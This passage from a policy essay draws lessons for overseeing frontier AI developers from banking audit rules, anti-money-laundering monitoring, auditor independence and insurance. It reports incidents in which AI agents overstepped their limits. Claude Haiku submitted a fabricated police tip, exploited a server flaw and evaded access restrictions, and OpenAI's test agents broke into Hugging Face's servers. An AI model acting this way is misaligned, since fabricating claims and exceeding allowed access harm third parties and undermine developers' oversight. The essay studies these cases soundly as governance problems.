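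A newly listed company normally doesn't have to make its first Section 404 assessment until its second annual report, which for Anthropic probably means early 2028. The assessment will cover its accounts, not its models. A similar rule for safety could have executives certify the claims that are easiest to check, such as which tests staff ran on which version of the model. The cost that hurt the small companies Iliev studied would matter little to a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

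### How banks validate their models

The last section described German banks whose risk models were too optimistic. One defence is to have people who didn't build a model look for faults in it before the bank relies on it.

American regulators set out this practice in 2011 in SR 11-7. People who write about AI governance still cite that guidance, but the three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

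The new guidance keeps the central idea of "effective challenge". The people who challenge a model need enough expertise to understand it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the company to get it changed. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its output with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it in use. They normally finish the first validation before anyone uses the model. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should tell users what remains unchecked and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

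Internal audit doesn't repeat this work. It checks whether the validation was rigorous and whether staff followed the bank's policies.

This guidance has two limits as a template for overseeing AI developers. First, it is unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Second, it excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are too new and changing too fast. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a coming request for information on how banks use such systems. The banking agencies have therefore not yet settled how a bank should validate a chatbot it buys, and they offer little help to the chatbot's developer.

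### Setting up internal audit at an AI developer

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss the practical choices in setting up internal audit in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They found little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' governance and organisational controls as a whole, or whether the companies complied with their own safety frameworks. Most outside reviews looked at particular models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, already calls for companies to assign responsibility for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that their risk management is adequate. An internal audit unit reporting to the board could provide that assurance.

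Auditors first need to decide what to audit. They could examine the model, for instance by checking whether its dangerous-capability tests were valid. They could examine the systems around it, such as access controls, logs and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Or they could examine governance, including who can approve a launch and whether bad news reaches the board. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, and auditing one requires the scarcest experts. Governance changes slowly, and auditors can study it through interviews and minutes. But a company's written policies can differ greatly from what it does. The credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet it left a known flaw unpatched until hackers used it.

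An AI developer can have its own employees do internal audits or hire an outside firm. Employees know the company and can review its secrets without the information leaving it, but outsiders may suspect them of being lenient with colleagues. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, though it knows less about the company and may also be selling it consultancy. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive on the staff brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024. Engineers who become auditors should wait before auditing controls they helped to design.

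Professional practice is to audit high-risk areas about once a year. Major AI models were coming out roughly every 110 days when Gomez and colleagues wrote, so yearly audits would miss most of them. They suggest yearly audits for governance and stable systems, more frequent audits for the riskiest areas, and rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after a shock. Software can check some controls continuously.

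What auditors can conclude depends on their access. With only policies and organisation charts, they can describe what the company intends. They can use procedures and system documents to judge whether a control is well designed, but they need interviews, incident records and logs to judge whether it works. Auditing a model may require access to its weights or internal reasoning, which are also targets for theft. OpenAI addressed this risk in one case by giving Apollo Research, an outside testing group, access to two models' reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate. If a company refuses access that an audit needs, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

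For most developers, the best place to begin is systems and governance, because those are the areas where an auditor can settle claims. Before Anthropic's four break-ins, for example, an internal auditor with no theory of AI models' goals could have caught the mistaken internet connection by running a small program in each test environment that tried to reach an outside website every hour.

### What banks do about suspicious customers

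Anti-money-laundering law goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley, because it makes a company look for other people's crimes. American banks must run a programme with written procedures, a responsible officer, staff training, checks on customers and independent testing. In outline, it works like this:

1. Software monitors payments and flags unusual ones, such as a small restaurant that suddenly deposits $200,000 in cash.
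2. The bank blocks payments to people or countries under sanctions. It can also refuse other business or close an account.
3. An analyst looks into each flag. Many have an innocent explanation.
4. If the suspicion survives and the sum is at least $5,000, the bank generally has 30 days from first detecting the facts to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's financial crimes unit, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must not tell the customer.
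5. Examiners and independent testers check whether the programme works, and the authorities can punish the bank if it doesn't.

The offence in the last step is running an inadequate programme, so a bank with poor procedures can be punished without proof that it knew about a particular crime. If its procedures are good, a bank may miss a clever criminal without being fined.

TD Bank is the largest example. In October 2024 the Canadian bank's American business pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to several agencies. From January 2018 to April 2024 its software did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. According to the Justice Department, the bank's internal auditors and its regulators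 repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring, but senior executives held the budget flat from year to year while the business grew.

The 92% figure is very useful to a regulator because it shows that the bank wasn't monitoring payments, without anyone having to judge how suspicious a payment was. An AI regulator could ask developers what share of their AI agents' activity is covered by any monitor. With such a figure, a regulator could have spotted the contractor chats that ran without Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

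### When everything gets reported

American financial firms file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, partly out of fear of missing a crime. A needless report takes some staff time, but missing a money launderer may lead to an investigation of the bank and make its whole programme look bad in hindsight.

Előd Takáts modelled the result in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In simplified form, suppose a report costs the bank c, and failing to report a launderer costs it L on average, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. The bank reports any transaction whose probability q of being criminal satisfies

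qL > c, or q > c/L.

If a bank spends $200 on each report and is fined $20,000 for each launderer it misses, it will report every transaction with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. A fine ten times higher lowers that threshold to 0.1%, and more than 99% of the extra reports will concern innocent people. If the government has no more investigators and can't tell strong reports from weak ones, it may catch fewer criminals than under the lower fine. A bank that reports every transaction gives the government no information about which ones are suspicious. Takáts found the American evidence consistent with the model and proposed lower fines and a fee for each report.

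A 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby that wants lighter reporting duties, found that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of reports. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators also search old ones years later when a name comes up. Even so, four million reports are probably too many for anyone to read carefully.

AI incident reporting could also flood regulators with reports. The first pass of Anthropic's search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and the search found four serious incidents. A law that heavily punished companies for every missed incident might lead them to send all the flagged transcripts to the regulator.

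### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

For now, the laws on AI incidents lean the other way and cover very little.

| Law | Deadline for the first report | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Death or injury from a stolen, tampered-with or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
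| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened | Largely the same as California |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the code of practice, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Serious incidents that a model directly or indirectly causes |

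California defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also lets members of the public report incidents. It exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. The section doesn't require the developer to tell anyone who was harmed, though the 24-hour rule can require it to notify the police or another authority.

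It can even be unclear which companies SB 53 covers. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but companies don't have to publish how many they used. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify as of late January. Anthropic had already published a framework for complying with the law by then, so the law probably covered more than those two companies.

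### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

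According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had treated the tip as spam and never passed it to detectives, called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable".

Anthropic learned it had something to report 72 days after the tip, and the phone call or letter came nine days later. California's 15-day deadline under SB 53 would have fallen on 13 October, so the company would have met it comfortably. The law almost certainly didn't apply, because nobody was hurt and Haiku may be too small to count as a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages reports about smaller models.

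The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made public on 9 October. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic told each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that in most cases Claude had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

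The company deserves some credit for publishing all this when no law obviously required it. A rival that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose and would have avoided the bad press.

### The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious. OpenAI's agents broke in on 9 July during a security test and continued until 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

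Hugging Face detected and removed the intruders without knowing whose they were, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected. Three days later OpenAI began investigating an attack on its own systems, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the attackers. Paganini (2026), citing Reuters, reports that somebody had alerted the FBI by that time. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

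SB 53 may have required OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody died or was injured, but a lawyer could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to get past its controls, and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Another could reply that a test of hacking ability is meant to provoke such behaviour. If the law did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it had until 4 August to report it. The EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 25 July, and New York's 72-hour deadline, had the RAISE Act been in force, on 23 July. OpenAI made a public statement before all three dates, though that statement was not a report to a regulator.

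The date of discovery matters more than the length of the deadline. If the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers saw in May had counted as discovery, a 15-day limit would have expired in June, before the agents reached Hugging Face. It apparently didn't count, so a company that looks less carefully gets more time to report.

Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. A 72-hour reporting rule would have shortened the seven-month delay by only a few days.

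Banks' 30-day deadline for reporting suspicious activity also starts at detection, but banks have a separate duty to run an adequate monitoring programme, and TD Bank was penalised for breaching it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents and to follow what they publish, but it sets no minimum standard. A duty to monitor is therefore the most valuable thing an AI regulator could borrow from anti-money-laundering law. The regulator might specify which agents' activity a developer must log, how soon somebody must review an alert, and how often the developer must test its monitors with planted incidents. Developers could report serious incidents at once and the rest as quarterly totals, keeping the records for inspection, to avoid the volume of paperwork that banks produce.

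The European Commission plans to investigate both Anthropic and OpenAI, and may first have to decide whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the companies can argue that they never intended to test anything in those conditions. If that argument succeeds, the Act will regulate developers least before a model's release, when they still have the most to learn about it.

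### When the people at the top are the problem

In practice, internal controls constrain everyone except the people who can change them. WorldCom's finance chief could order staff to make false entries, and TD Bank's executives could underfund monitoring while their auditors complained. Auditors call this management override, and better written procedures do not prevent it.

The usual protection is a direct line from internal audit to independent directors, which worked for Cooper. But the directors must want to know about problems and be able to act on them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal lost their seats. A law firm later reviewed the affair for the company and concluded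 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, a chief audit executive with a complaint about a popular chief executive would have had reason to doubt that that board could do much about it.

A developer can make it harder for executives to override internal controls, for example by requiring the directors' consent before anyone dismisses the chief audit executive or cuts the audit budget. It can also require a written record, copied to the board, each time an executive waives a safety rule. If the directors approve of the waiver, neither measure helps, and someone outside the company has to be able to see it.

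The US Federal Reserve plans to rely more on banks' internal auditors, but only where it rates the audit function satisfactory, as the consultancy Forvis Mazars (2025) explains. In the 2026 Risk.net article *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, regulators and risk managers warned that US banking agencies were replacing supervisors with auditors while cutting their own staff. They expected business units to put more pressure on audit teams as a result. This is plausible, because a business unit has more to gain from getting an audit finding softened when that finding may be the only one a supervisor acts on.

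In 2005 American regulators stopped requiring banks with between $500 million and $1 billion in assets to have an outside auditor vouch for their internal controls. Supervisors had the staff to compensate, and Gopalan, Imdieke and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on External Assurance in Bank Monitoring*, found that examiners then spent longer on those banks' controls and gave the banks lower confidential ratings. The banks also reported more doubtful loans while examiners were present, but no more overdue ones, which suggests that the examiners had become stricter, not that the banks had got worse. AI developers have no examiners who could do the same, so a regulator that relied on their internal auditors would have no backup.

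## Choosing, paying and supervising outside auditors

Unlike internal auditors, outside auditors aren't employees of the company they check, but in most industries that company still chooses and pays them. This arrangement, known as auditee-pays, gives an auditor a reason to be lenient with its client.

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault at a client worth $12 million in future fees. Clients leave for all sorts of reasons, so even a clean report carries a 10% chance of losing this one. After an adverse report the chance is 60%. The expected cost of honesty is

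(0.60 − 0.10) × $12 million = $6 million.

A regulator could use fines to outweigh an auditor's financial incentive to please its client. But if it catches only one false report in twenty, the fine has to exceed $120 million to deter lying, and that would bankrupt most audit firms. The other approach is to have somebody else assign the auditor at random and to bar the client from dismissing it, so that an adverse report no longer affects the auditor's income.

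Auditors have traditionally argued that their reputation is worth more than any client. Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, is the best-known counterexample.

### Enron, Wirecard and the value of a reputation

Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it advice. Enron paid about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was sometimes checking work it had helped to design. In February 2001 Andersen's senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. They thought its fees might reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped one of its own accounting specialists, Carl Bass, from advising on the account. Bass had objected to some of Enron's methods.

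Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents about the company, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little remained of the firm, which had employed 85,000 people.

Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had strong reason to protect its reputation. But the Houston partners who ran the account had much more to lose from upsetting Enron. The common safeguard of capping the share of a firm's revenue that may come from one client would not have helped, because Enron's share was so small.

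After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made independent directors responsible for hiring them, but the audited company still pays. Europe also kept the system in which companies pay their own auditors. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade and, according to the Financial Times, went more than three years without asking a Singapore bank directly about money that Wirecard said it held there. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients.

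### What happened when factories could not choose their auditors

These scandals show that auditors sometimes fail, but not how much of the failure comes from who pays them. The best evidence on that is an experiment with factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

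From 1996, the most polluting factories in Gujarat needed a yearly audit, in which an outside firm visited three times to measure their emissions. The rules already included some of the usual safeguards. An audit firm could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. Yet many auditors evidently weren't taking proper measurements, which cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200.

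The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
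4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the factories that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where an invented number would be unlikely to raise questions.

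In 29% of readings across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a factory had met the standard. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the result isn't explained by better auditors volunteering for the better-paid work.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts and many were still over the limit afterwards. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so those factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few very dirty factories under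 the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes also support one another. A factory could bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if there were no back-checks, and a randomly assigned auditor might still skip the work without a fixed fee that covered it.

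Two conditions that held in Gujarat may not hold for AI. First, a second team could measure the same chimney and get roughly the same number. An AI company's records and repeatable tests can be checked this way, but a judgment about a model's goals can't, because two honest experts may disagree. Second, the regulator had a history of acting on what it learned. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at about one factory in ten. An honest audit of an AI developer will change little if no one acts on a bad result.

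### When rating agencies compete

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, but since the 1970s the large agencies have mostly charged the borrower. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors, that rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

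Competition between rating agencies may make ratings less accurate, even though a careless agency could lose investors' trust. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined the growth of Fitch, which challenged the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In industries where Fitch gained more ground, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the data in 2015 and argued that differences between industries, not Fitch's growth, explained the higher ratings. The finding is therefore less secure than the one from Gujarat, but it agrees with the results from New York's garages, which passed more cars when they had more rivals nearby.

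The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies at random. In 2010, after highly rated mortgage securities had helped cause the financial crisis, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to rate such securities. The final law asked the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it. In a 2013 paper, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

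### Auditing the auditors

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress continued to let companies pay their own auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise those auditors. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so the auditors it inspects can't threaten to withhold its funding.

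Every year, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often risky ones, and review the auditors' working papers. Their most serious finding is that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, which can be true even if the accounts were right. The PCAOB publishes these findings, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

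Inspections seem to improve audits. Some countries, including China and several in Europe, kept PCAOB inspectors out for years even though their companies were listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. These differences did not exist before inspections began. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings after inspections started, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

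Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, through people it had hired from the regulator and a contact still working there. Its staff then revised the working papers for some of those audits to improve the inspection results. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI developer that learned an auditor's test questions in advance could similarly train its model to pass them.

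The PCAOB is now much weaker. The SEC, which oversees it, can dismiss its members at will. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reported that the SEC had removed four of the five board members. The board's 2026 budget fell 9.4% to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay fell 52%, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. The trade publication Canadian Accountant, citing the Financial Times, reported that the board had about 500 people examining audits in December 2025 and planned to cut that number substantially.

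Meanwhile, inspection results at the four biggest firms improved. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they checked there in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At EY, the rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, doubts that audits improved so fast. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that random variation had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of producing the latest drop in the deficiency rate. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement, but published none this time. It also approved the four reports over nine weeks, though it had approved all four on one day the year before. Kramer suspects that the new board, or less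 likely the SEC, removed findings after firms objected. The PCAOB's new chair used to work at EY, as did the SEC official with the power to review disputed findings.

Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The firms may have improved, as they had in the two previous years. But outsiders can't tell whether they did, which is a serious weakness in a body meant to make audits believable. The budget process makes this worse, because the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* includes the argument that if rising deficiency rates once justified more money, falling rates should justify less. On that reasoning, an inspector that stops looking for faults will find fewer of them and then lose the staff it would need to find them.

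### How outsiders assess AI developers today

No equivalent of the PCAOB supervises the people who assess frontier AI developers. Brundage and colleagues surveyed these assessments as of January 2026 and found that companies usually arranged them voluntarily, under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Most assessors could only send a model questions and read its answers. They seldom had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Some found that the company had changed the model during their tests. Developers sometimes published the results without naming the assessor.

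The money for outside assessments came from philanthropy and from the developers. Refusing the developers' money, as METR did when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, removes only part of the pressure on an assessor, which also needs the company's permission to see its next model. If a critical report puts that access at risk, even a nonprofit that charges nothing has a reason to soften its criticism. Central funding would not remove that pressure unless the law also guaranteed access.

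The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring outside audits of AI developers. Its signatories must have outsiders evaluate their most capable models, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta had not signed the code when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

### Four levels of AI audit

Brundage and colleagues propose to turn these loose arrangements into a profession. Their auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harm that emerges from people's use of AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Looking beyond single models also matters for security, because a company might protect its public product well but leave the model's weights poorly protected on an internal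 server.

They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how far to trust an audit.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors see | What they could still miss | When it might be feasible (forecast of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Anything the company hides; gaps between paperwork and practice | Already |
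| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the models' inner workings, logs, decision records, staff from several teams | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any record, decision or employee they ask for | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident hardware and surprise inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

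An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, which can catch carelessness or a misleading choice of results. Only the top two levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, and the dates for both assume large investments in the necessary technology soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. METR has since had deeper access to Anthropic than most assessors get, but used it to answer one question about the company's research rather than to examine its safety practices as a whole.

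The audits available now can find sloppy work, but a company that sets out to deceive its auditors would probably succeed, which is a problem for a regulator worried about incentive-driven misconduct. AAL-2 is still worth requiring because sloppy work is common and a false statement to an auditor leaves a record that a court can use later.

The proposed independence rules mostly come from finance. An auditor's fee couldn't depend on its findings. Auditors couldn't sell consulting to the companies they audit, and people moving between an auditor and a company it audits would have to wait before working on an audit. Lead auditors couldn't directly own shares in a company they audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them, because so many AI experts hold such shares that a complete ban might leave too few auditors.

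The limit on relying on one client is harder to copy in AI auditing. Financial auditors often consider it risky for one client to provide 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. To keep every client below 15%, an auditor needs at least seven of similar size, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire the same firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest either setting a higher limit or having auditors take on other kinds of work to reduce each client's share of their fees.

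One proposal is for a body like the PCAOB that would accredit AI auditors, have a second auditor repeat some audits, and withdraw accreditation for bad work. To make the body harder to capture, several governments would appoint its board, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing. The PCAOB's recent history is a good argument for involving several governments, since one agency could replace nearly all of the PCAOB's board.

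They list several alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor, without choosing between them. A regulator could run a central fund, the whole industry could pay a levy, or the money could come from insurers or from businesses that use the models in high-stakes work. They wanted progress on this by the end of 2026.

A levy looks affordable. If AAL-3 audits cost $5 million a year each, auditing six developers would take $30 million, about a tenth of the fee that funds the PCAOB. The regulator could use the money to assign accredited auditors at random and have a second team repeat a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat. With so few auditors and developers, the regulator would often be drawing from only two or three qualified teams, but random assignment would still stop a developer from dropping an auditor because of a bad report.

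### Licensed verifiers

Lawmakers have mostly taken up a different idea, in which the state would set safety outcomes and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a related version. They argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and that written rules soon go out of date, whereas private verifiers could keep up with the technology and compete to find better methods. Another argument, published in Fortune (2026), is that most safety expertise is now inside the developers and that steady demand for verification would build it up elsewhere.

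AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) also published, describes how far the idea has got:

- The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not make it immune.
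- California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. It failed in the latest session.
- Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO, which would bring back the $6 million problem from the start of this section. Supporters count on competition to raise standards, but it could lower them if developers shop for the easiest certificate. Licensing may not prevent this, since Gujarat's auditors were licensed too. The state would have to inspect the IVOs' work, which requires some expertise, and the main argument for IVOs is that the state lacks that expertise.

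An IVO also needs a definite standard to certify against. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Without them, an IVO could do little more than check that a developer follows its own framework, which the developer can rewrite.

Most of these faults can be fixed without abandoning the IVO scheme. The regulator could assign the IVO, collect the fee and pay for repeat checks. Shielding certified developers from lawsuits is riskier, because a lenient certificate would then be worth even more to the developer, and people harmed by its model might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues think the case for such a shield is strongest where users knowingly misuse a model in ways that best practice could not have prevented.

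### Insurers as checkers

The alternative in AI Frontiers is to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose money if it misjudged the risk, so it would have a reason to examine developers closely and charge more for poor safety. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would eventually have to pay for its clients' accidents.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and there is a 2% chance each year of an incident that costs that much. The insurer's expected loss is $20 million a year. If a $1 million audit leads to fixes that halve the risk, the expected loss falls by $10 million a year, so the insurer will pay for the audit and insist on the fixes.

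For a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, the insurer's expected loss is only $100,000 a year, because its payout is capped at $1 billion even if the damage reaches $500 billion. The same audit would cost ten times as much as the expected loss it might prevent. Insurers therefore have good reason to check for frequent, moderate harms, but little reason to check for the rare disasters that worry AI safety researchers most. Lawmakers could require far higher coverage, if any insurer has the capital to provide it. They would also have to ban developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, since that would put nobody else's money at risk.

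Insurers also lack the data to set a price, because they normally start from past losses and frontier AI has caused no catastrophes. By the method used earlier for clean test results, 20 developer-years without a disaster are compatible with any annual risk up to about 14%. The fair price of $1 billion in cover could then be anything from almost nothing to $140 million a year.

Insurance against hacking shows how slowly such data can accumulate. LawAI explains that most companies kept attacks quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, so early policies mainly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that market took roughly 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers could not verify clients' security well enough to improve it. Compulsory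 reporting of AI incidents would help build up data, though mostly on common incidents.

Insurers may also prefer not to look for flaws in their clients' systems. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes a cyber insurer that risked being sued if it found a flaw in a client's network and did nothing about it. Clients feared that an insurer would use their internal data against them in a dispute over a claim. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI.

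The nuclear industry is the strongest counterexample, because insurers covered American reactors from the 1950s with almost no history of accidents. Reddy describes how the insurers' engineers inspected the plants and recommended improvements, while premiums rewarded safer operators. But the government helped create that market by capping the operators' liability, and it had its own inspectors in the plants. Reactors also changed slowly, and engineers had a far better understanding of how they could fail than anyone has of how a frontier model might.

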